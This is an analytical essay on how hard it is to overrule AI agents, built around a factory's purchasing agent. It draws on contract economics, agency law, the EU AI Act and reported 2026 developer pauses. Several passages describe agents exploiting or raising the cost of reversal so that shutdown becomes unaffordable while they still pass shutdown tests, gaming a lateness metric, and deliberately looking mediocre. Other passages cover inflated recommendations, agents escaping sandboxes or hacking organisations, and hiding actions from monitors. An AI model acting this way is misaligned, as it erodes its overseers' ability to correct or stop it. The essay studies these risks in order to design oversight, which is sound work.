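Overruling an AI can become more expensive over time, most obviously because people lose the skill to do the work themselves. Suppose an AI agent places orders for a factory that has four days of stock and loses $50,000 for each day its assembly line stands idle. In the agent's first month, the staff who used to place the orders are still there and can take over within four days, so stopping the agent costs almost nothing. Two years later they have left, and new staff need 19 days to learn the job. Stopping the agent would then leave the line idle for 15 days, at a cost of $750,000.

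If the overpriced seals cost the company $25,000 a month, and it can end the problem only by stopping the agent, stopping it would take 30 months to pay for itself. A company that planned to replace the agent in two years anyway would lose less by putting up with the fault, which would cost $600,000 over that time. Postponing the decision also looks cheap, since each month of delay costs only $25,000.

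Another AI system could take over sooner, but only if it is about as skilled and doesn't share the fault. Some work also can't stop halfway. If an AI system controls the pouring of molten iron for pump housings, the safe time to stop it is between castings. An overseer who can wait 20 minutes loses very little, but one who has to act at once may ruin the casting or injure someone.

Competitors can also raise the cost of overruling an AI. Suppose two AI developers find the same fault in their systems, and pausing to fix it is worth 6 to each. If only one pauses, it also loses 10 as customers move to its rival, which gains 10. Whatever the other does, each developer does better by carrying on, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if the other pauses, and 0 instead of −4 if the other doesn't. If they decide together to pause, neither loses customers to the other, and each gets 6.

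Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same comparison to the real companies. It quotes OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who said developers had to coordinate a slowdown for people to survive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safe practices spread when other companies copy them to attract staff and customers, and that the leading company has the most influence of this kind. Anthropic would therefore lose influence as well as sales if it paused for long. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without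 being in the lead.

### How an agent can gain latitude without a threat

An AI agent that can foresee c can exploit it without making any demands. Suppose the purchasing agent can choose from four suppliers. One makes the best offer, and the other three would cost the company $2,000, $4,000 and $20,000 more. Training has left the agent preferring the more expensive suppliers, which answer emails faster.

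If reversing an order is free, a well-informed overseer will reverse any order that isn't for the best offer, so the agent has no reason to choose another. If a reversal costs $5,000, the agent can choose the supplier that costs $4,000 extra, and she will let the order stand. If a reversal costs $25,000, the agent can choose the most expensive supplier. The agent hasn't lied or hidden anything, and it would still obey an order to stop.

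But small losses add up. Suppose she can also remove the agent altogether for $25,000. At a loss of $4,000 per order, she should keep the agent if she expects six more orders ($24,000) but remove it if she expects seven ($28,000). Orders the company has already paid for don't count, because removing the agent won't recover that money. To keep its position, an agent would therefore have to limit the total future losses she expects from it, not just the loss on each order.

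The agent could also increase c, for example by signing longer contracts or placing orders well before anyone reviews them. It could learn to do this without anyone giving it that aim. If the company counts every reversed order as a failure during training, the agent can score well either by placing good orders or by placing orders that are too expensive to reverse. We would need experiments to find out how readily existing systems learn the second method.

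A shutdown test might not reveal this behaviour. Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible system have no reason to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and one way to prevent a press is to make the overseer lose so much by it that she can't reasonably give the order. An agent that did this would still pass a test that only checks whether it stops when told to.

### Can people lose influence without a takeover?

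*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. People influence the economy and the state openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies and governments need them. For instance, a government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

As AI systems become able to do more of this work, each company or government agency has its own reasons to use them, such as lower costs or pressure from competitors. Each then needs people less and has less reason to serve them. The effects can reinforce one another, because companies that earn money with few workers can use it to influence politics, and the resulting laws may make it easier to do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future in this way, even without a hostile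 AI system or a sudden leap in ability. They regard such a loss as an existential catastrophe.

Contingent delegation helps explain why people might not simply reverse the process. The pump company can dismiss its agent if it is willing to lose money for a few weeks. Going back would cost far more for a country that ran its hospitals, tax offices and power grid on AI, and no single company or voter could pay for it. People would still have the legal right to go back, but using it would become more and more expensive.

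Critics question whether the process could stay gradual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. But AI development depends on companies, power supplies and governments. If mass unemployment or political conflict disrupted them, progress might stall, or a sudden crisis might replace the slow decline.

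The arithmetic of contingent delegation also raises an objection to the gradual scenario, because the gain from correcting a harm grows with the harm. People who would not pay $5,000 to avoid a loss of $2,000 would pay it to avoid a loss of $20,000. The scenario therefore requires either that the cost of going back grow faster than the harm, or that the people who decide don't suffer most of the harm. The second condition is quite plausible, since a company that replaces its workers saves on wages while the rest of society bears much of the harm. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that such a loss of influence could happen, and they don't estimate how likely it is.

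### What AI developers stopped in 2026

AI developers offer an early test of whether dependence on AI makes people unwilling to stop it. They own the weights, control the machines, and know more about their models than any customer does. They also rely heavily on AI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line.

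METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). By that estimate, six weeks of work without AI would set the company back almost three weeks. The setback would be larger if its engineers were out of practice at working without AI.

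Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them. Its reasoning concerned a developer that pauses alone while others continue. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, so the promise no longer covers the cases where a pause would do more damage to its competitive position.

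Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed important work later in the year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists two concerns, the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

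Those rules had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that much of its research on Astra and on cybersecurity had to wait until it met a stricter security standard.

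A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and then fixed the flaws they found, so it relied on AI to decide when it was safe to resume.

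Outside evaluators also found weaknesses. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported on 22 October that agents could have used one flaw in OpenAI's internal systems to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

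OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough at staying within what users had authorised, or accurate enough in telling them what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI set no new date.

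OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept some of what it had put into the model. It had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, and it plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of August, it announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, its first interruption of training.

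On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The decision came less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

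Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It paused the general release of new frontier models too, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays". Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price the week before the announcement, so that fall doesn't show what investors thought the pretraining delay would cost.

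### How expensive were these pauses?

These decisions are good evidence that the two developers could still stop important work, and would do so even when it put them at a disadvantage. By late 2026, heavy reliance on AI had not made every pause too expensive. Anthropic delayed its next model without an unconditional pledge to do so, but the lack of one left it free to choose when to stop and for how long.

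But these pauses were relatively easy for the developers, which mostly held back future models while they went on selling existing ones. Delaying training loses a developer time, but withdrawing a popular model immediately reduces its revenue and disrupts its customers' work. OpenAI's September pause came closest to testing how much the company itself depended on its models, because it also covered internal use of the best ones, but it lasted less than two weeks. These cases don't show whether the developers could have sustained longer pauses.

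Anthropic's new waiting period gives some idea of how long a developer will wait voluntarily. Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, so that AI systems can't improve themselves too fast for people to follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis and may extend it. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. That fits the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would make its rivals wait too.

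Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The events of 2026 did not test that promise, because he still believed AI could be built safely.

The public record probably also makes developers look more willing to stop than they are. Companies announce the pauses they make but have little reason to announce the ones they considered and rejected as too expensive. Without knowing about those, nobody can work out how often cost kept a company from pausing.

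### Can users and governments afford to stop?

Stopping an AI can be harder on a customer than on its developer. OpenAI can delay its next model and keep using the last one, but if the pump company stops its only purchasing agent, it has no earlier purchasing department to return to. The customer also has no say in when the developer withdraws a model, so the pump company may have to find a replacement because of a fault that matters little in purchasing.

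Two cases from 2026 show that a government can overrule an AI developer. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The immediate losses fell mostly on the developers and their customers, who had not had long to build their work around the new models. A government that switched off AI in its own tax offices or armed forces would bear the losses itself, possibly after years without the staff who used to do the work.

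## What makes a formal right to overrule effective?

The AI developers that paused in 2026 had engineers who could find out what was wrong with their models, and older models to sell while they waited. The pump company's head of purchasing has neither, but the company can still strengthen her control over the agent by getting her better information, deciding in advance when the agent loses its freedom to act, and bringing in outsiders to check it. These measures don't help if the agent ignores an order to stop, so the company also needs a system whose design makes it obey.

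### When is more time worth paying for?

The simplest way to make a right to overrule effective is to give the overseer fewer systems to supervise and more time before a decision takes effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates make more of the decisions when their superior is overloaded or the matter is urgent, so with less overload and urgency the overseer should make more of them.

Extra time is worth more for some decisions than for others. A long seal contract gains the company $30,000 if it works out and loses $120,000 if it doesn't. If a thorough check always shows which it will be, its value depends on how good the agent's contracts already are:

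| Share of contracts that are good | Average result without a check | Average result with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 (refuse all) | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 80% | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 90% | $15,000 | $27,000 | $12,000 |
| 99% | $28,500 | $29,700 | $1,200 |

The check is worth most at 80 per cent, where she would otherwise be indifferent between approving and refusing. If each check costs $2,000 in staff time, she should check every contract in the first three rows and none in the last.

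A three-day hold on long contracts loses any discount that expires in two days. The hold also adds no information by itself, so the head of purchasing needs to use those three days to read something the agent didn't write.

### Advisers with opposed interests

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) why an organisation may learn more from two opposed advisers than from one neutral adviser. Their argument applies when advisers are rewarded based on the decision because the quality of their research is hard to measure.

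Suppose the company buys seals from a supplier month by month. It would sign a three-year contract if it had only evidence in the supplier's favour, and drop the supplier if it had only evidence against. With neither or both, it would keep buying month by month. Searching for either kind of evidence costs an adviser $100 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The company pays him only if his advice changes what it does.

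An adviser who searches on one side has a 40 per cent chance of being paid. Searching on both raises that to only 48 per cent, because the second piece of evidence often cancels the first, so he needs a fee of $1,250 to make the second search worthwhile. If the company instead hires two advisers, and pays one only if it signs and the other only if it drops the supplier, searching raises each adviser's chance of payment from zero to 24 per cent. A fee of $417 is then enough, and the two searches cost the company $200 on average instead of $600. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no fee would persuade a single adviser to do both.

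Each advocate has a reason to hide evidence that hurts his own side, so the company depends on the other advocate to find it. The purchasing agent already argues for its own proposals, so the company mainly needs someone to argue against them. The production manager would be a good choice, since his assembly line stops when the seals fail.

A second AI system could read far more contracts than he could, and opposed rewards would motivate it to look for bad ones. But Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the trouble with AI agents is often competence. A reviewing system may search hard and still not recognise a certain kind of bad contract.

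Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts are bad. An AI reviewer passes all the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. It passes 15 of those 20 because it has learned to treat quick email replies as a sign of a good supplier, and it misses the other five by chance. An independent second reviewer that also missed a fifth of bad contracts would let only four through, while a second copy of the same AI would let through about 15. If the head of purchasing uses two copies but believes their reviews are independent, she will think 0.4 per cent of the approved contracts are bad, when the true figure is 1.6 per cent.

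Kolt warns about this effect. AI systems that monitor other AI systems can fail in the same ways, and if their presence makes people trust the arrangement more, a failure does more damage. Telling the second system to argue against every contract wouldn't fix a blind spot that both systems share, but giving it different evidence, such as warranty claims instead of emails, might. The company could test this by adding some contracts it knows are bad to the pile and counting how many pass both reviews.

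### Control that moves when things go badly

An overseer who can't check every decision may still be able to tell when things in general are going badly. Aghion and Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992) studies contracts that put someone in charge based on that general knowledge. Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001) illustrates their model with a founder who runs a project with an investor's money and receives 10 per cent of what it earns. Continuing the project is worth $100 to her in satisfaction and reputation. Closing it early saves money, and the worse the project is going, the more it saves.

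| Saved by closing | Better for the two together | Founder's choice | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Close | Continue | Close |
| $80 | Continue | Continue | Close |

Whoever has permanent control makes one mistake. The founder would keep the failing project open, but bargaining can correct this because the investor gains $180 if she closes it, and she will agree to do so for any payment above $80. The investor would close the better project, and bargaining can't correct this because the founder would have to pay him at least $72 to keep it open, and she has no money.

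Aghion and Bolton therefore let the investor take over only after an event that a court could verify, such as low earnings, as long as he can still expect to recover his money. Vauhkonen (2002) later showed in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* that their main result on shifting control needs an additional condition. Control never has to shift if the project earns enough to repay the investor whatever the founder decides, so she can safely keep every decision in that case. The pump company's equivalent would be orders that it can return for a full refund.

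Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) looked for such clauses in 213 investments by 14 American venture capital firms in 119 young companies. Voting control could change hands, depending on later events, in 18 per cent of all financings and 25 per cent of first rounds. In about 15 per cent of financings, investors held back part of the money until the company had met certain conditions. Control could also move away from investors, because in 95 per cent of financings their special rights ended automatically if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid.

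This is good evidence that experienced investors with their own returns at stake find such clauses worth negotiating. It doesn't show that the clauses work, because Kaplan and Strömberg described contracts and did not measure whether companies with them did better. Investors also didn't rely on these clauses alone. They held a majority of the votes in 53 per cent of financings even if the company met all its targets.

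In these contracts control passes to the investor after bad results. Hart points out that the theory would also allow it to pass after good results, for instance when a start-up has outgrown its founder's abilities. He suggests that a founder would not work hard for a success that would lose her the job, and that she might even waste money to make a good year look bad. If a company took decisions away from an AI agent because its results were unusually good, the agent could have a similar reason to look mediocre.

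### A rule for the purchasing agent

The pump company can use this structure without giving any weight to the agent's preferences. In nine months out of ten, the agent chooses suppliers well, and letting it order without review saves $10,000 in staff time. In the tenth, it chooses badly, and the lack of review costs the company $50,000. If staff approve every order, the company avoids the loss but also gives up the saving.

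The company adopts a rule that if more than five deliveries are late in the first days of a month, the head of purchasing approves every order until the month ends. The count is an imperfect guide to whether the month is bad. It might exceed five in eight out of ten bad months, but also in one out of ten good months. Yerramilli models a similar problem, in which an investor and a manager can base their contract on a performance measure that is only loosely related to the firm's true condition.

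| Arrangement | Average monthly result |
|---|---|
| Approve every order | $0 |
| Leave the agent alone | $4,000 |
| Rule with a perfect measure | $9,000 |
| Rule with an imperfect measure | $7,100 |
| Rule with a measure the agent controls | −$1,000 |

The imperfect rule still does much better than either fixed arrangement. In the last row, the agent learns to accept later delivery dates, so fewer deliveries count as late. The count never reaches six, so the rule never takes effect. The company spends $5,000 a month on the extra stock it needs while it waits, so it would have done better with no rule.

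Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrated this distortion with teachers paid by test scores, and the economists they draw on recommend weaker incentives for what is easy to measure. The pump company could instead use a measure the agent can't affect, such as the hours the assembly line is idle. But the line may not stop until weeks after a bad order, and by then the order may be too expensive to reverse.

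*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a more general version called graduated authority. An agent with a poor record, or none, works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good record works mostly alone. The paper notes that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose an agent gets 95 per cent of screw orders right but only 60 per cent of long seal contracts, which are profitable only if at least 80 per cent are good. If it accepts only screw orders, its record will look excellent, but a company that trusted it with seal contracts on that basis would lose money. The paper therefore proposes separate credentials for each kind of work.

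It also proposes that an agent's permissions should end automatically if its record suddenly worsens or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. The agent then stops until someone restores its access, whereas under an ordinary veto it stays in charge if the overseer is busy or hesitant. The paper warns that hasty reassignment can send a task back and forth between agents or set off further reassignments, and it suggests waiting periods to prevent this. The paper does not test this design.

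Any such rule works only if someone can take over. The figures above are based on the head of purchasing being able to approve a month's orders at no more than the normal staff cost. If her experienced buyers have left and taking over would cost $60,000, she will suspend the rule the first time it applies, because a bad month costs only $50,000.

### Delegate, ask or average?

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows why, when an agent has his own agenda, keeping a decision and asking his advice may be no safer for a company than letting him decide.

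The company needs some number of seals between 0 and 100 thousand, with every number equally likely, and only the agent knows how many. The agent always wants 10 thousand more than the company needs. The company's loss is the square of the error in thousands, so an error of 20 thousand is four times as bad as an error of 10 thousand. If the agent decides, the error is always 10 thousand and the loss is 100.

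If the head of purchasing decides after asking, she can't trust the agent's figure, because it would add 10, and if she subtracted 10 it would add more. It can credibly tell her only whether the need is below or above 30. She then orders the middle of that range, 15 or 65. The agent has no reason to lie, since at a true need of exactly 30 it wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Her average loss is about 308, three times the loss from letting the agent decide.

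As the agent's bias grows, its advice becomes vaguer, and once the bias reaches 25 the agent can tell the principal nothing credible. She should still delegate until the bias is about 29, beyond which she does better to order 50 and accept a loss of 833. In this example, she never does best by keeping the decision and asking the agent for advice. Dessein concludes more generally that a principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

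Two of his assumptions matter for AI. One is that the subordinate shades his reports to get his way. If an AI system reported the true figure, the principal's best choice would be to ask it and then decide herself, which would involve no loss. The other is that the principal knows how biased the subordinate is. If the bias is instead 10 with a probability of three-quarters and 60 otherwise, she should keep the decision, even though the average bias of 22.5 looks low enough to delegate. The loss from delegating is the square of the bias, so it averages 975.

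A spending cap does better than either. If the agent may order anything up to 70, the average loss falls to about 408. The cap raises the loss only from 100 to about 153 when the agent's bias is small, and cuts it from 3,600 to 1,170 when the bias is large. This is a good argument for the caps in graduated authority, which don't require anyone to judge individual orders.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes dividing authority by degree. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a method it has already validated. If the AI recommends 80 thousand seals, the company's old stock formula gives 50 thousand, and the AI's weight is 0.3, the company orders 59 thousand. The weight changes with outside evidence of the AI's reliability and with the risk involved. Dixon does not count the AI's own statements of confidence as grounds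 for trust.

Dixon compared this adaptive rule, mostly in simulations, with five simpler ones, such as a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The adaptive rule scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that moved quickly towards the validated method did best. But the scores measure the objective that the adaptive rule is designed to maximise, so they are weaker evidence than results from a working organisation.

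Averaging works for quantities, such as how much to order or invest, but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign an exclusive contract or shut an agent down. It also requires the company to keep the old method running, which costs money and becomes harder as staff leave. And unlike Dessein's subordinate, the AI in this model doesn't exaggerate. An agent that wanted an order of 80 thousand seals and knew its recommendation had a weight of 0.3 could recommend 150 thousand, and the formula would produce the order it wanted.

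### Does asking for help reveal anything?

An overseer would need fewer safeguards if she could tell which systems share her goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might reveal this, because a misaligned system loses more by asking. Suppose the head of purchasing would replace 10 per cent of a well-aligned agent's long contracts and 60 per cent of a misaligned agent's, and each replacement lowers the agent's score on its own objective by 10 points. Asking about a contract then lowers the well-aligned agent's score by 1 point on average and the misaligned agent's by 6. If the company offers a reward worth 4 points for asking, only the well-aligned agent will ask.

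They recognise that a misaligned agent could still collect the reward by asking about boxes of screws, where it loses nothing by asking. The company can count only requests about long contracts. But if it already knows which decisions a misaligned agent would most want to keep from her, it can require her approval for all of them. The signal is useful mainly when there are too many such decisions to review, and she could use a few voluntary requests to judge how far to trust the rest.

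The reward is also a problem. In Spence's account of education, able and less able workers value a higher wage equally, but the obvious reward for an AI agent is more freedom on other orders, which is worth most to an agent that would use it in ways the company wouldn't like. If that freedom is worth 4 points to the well-aligned agent and 9 to the misaligned one, both will ask, and the company will learn nothing. Money wouldn't solve this, since AI agents don't value it by default. Kolt adds that an agent built to care about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

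The signal also fails if the overseer knows too little. If she approves whatever the agent shows her, neither agent loses anything by asking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present the idea as speculative and do not test it. On these figures, the signal could add to an informed overseer's knowledge but not replace it.

### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent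 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Buying seals is not a listed use, so the pump company's agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even after those dates.

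Article 14 provides more than a formal right, because it requires somebody to build the stop button and supply the means of understanding the system. But it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, so a manager may have only 12 seconds for each order. She can know that she relies too much on the agent and still not have time to do anything about it. Even if the system can be stopped safely, the organization may not be able to bear the consequences of stopping it. The two-person rule adds a second check, but both people may have the same training and the same reason to agree.

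Under the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a principal can end the relationship by withdrawing the agent's authority, a right much like the head of purchasing's. Kolt examines what normally makes this right effective and finds that each support is weaker when the agent is an AI. Fines and prison deter people, but an AI agent may value neither money nor freedom. Monitoring is expensive when agents work at superhuman speed, and it identifies problems without preventing them. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a basic contradiction in asking people to monitor systems built to outperform them. Termination may cost too much, or the agent may resist it.

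A principal may have the legal right to stop an AI agent's helper programs but no practical way to do it. Agency law usually lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. But an AI agent can create helpers in seconds, and they may keep running after it is stopped. The head of purchasing could withdraw the agent's authority while three of its helpers went on placing orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving each helper only the permissions its task needs, and cancelling the permissions of every helper down the chain when the company cancels the agent's. The head of purchasing could then stop the helpers in practice, as agency law already entitles her to do.

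Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable for harm. An AI agent can keep a far more detailed record of its work than an employee would. Liability can also fall on the companies behind the agent, which do care about money and reputation.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

In 2026, leading developers promised to let outsiders examine their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary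 and legally unenforceable, and the Associated Press describes it as a promise to "self-police".

These commitments could supply information that customers and governments lack. METR and Redwood's October report on the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring shows what such access can reveal. But an evaluator can't stop a training run unless the developer or the law gives it that power. Without that power, an evaluator that finds a serious flaw has to persuade the developer or alert someone who can act.

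The right's effectiveness also depends on who pays for audits. Hart notes that a shareholder with a small stake has little reason to spend time improving a company's management, because the other shareholders receive most of the benefit. Similarly, an AI developer's customer, such as the pump company, would pay the full cost of an audit but get a tiny part of the benefit, so the developer or a government will usually have to pay. If the developer pays and can choose another auditor next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

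A developer could give an evaluator's findings more force by attaching a consequence to them in advance, as venture capital contracts do with low earnings. It might agree that training stops when an evaluator confirms a serious flaw, and resumes only after the evaluator has checked the repair. Nobody would then have to win an argument about whether the flaw justified the delay. The developer could still weaken the arrangement by limiting what the evaluator sees, and an evaluator who knows that reporting a flaw will delay the developer by several weeks may hesitate to report it.
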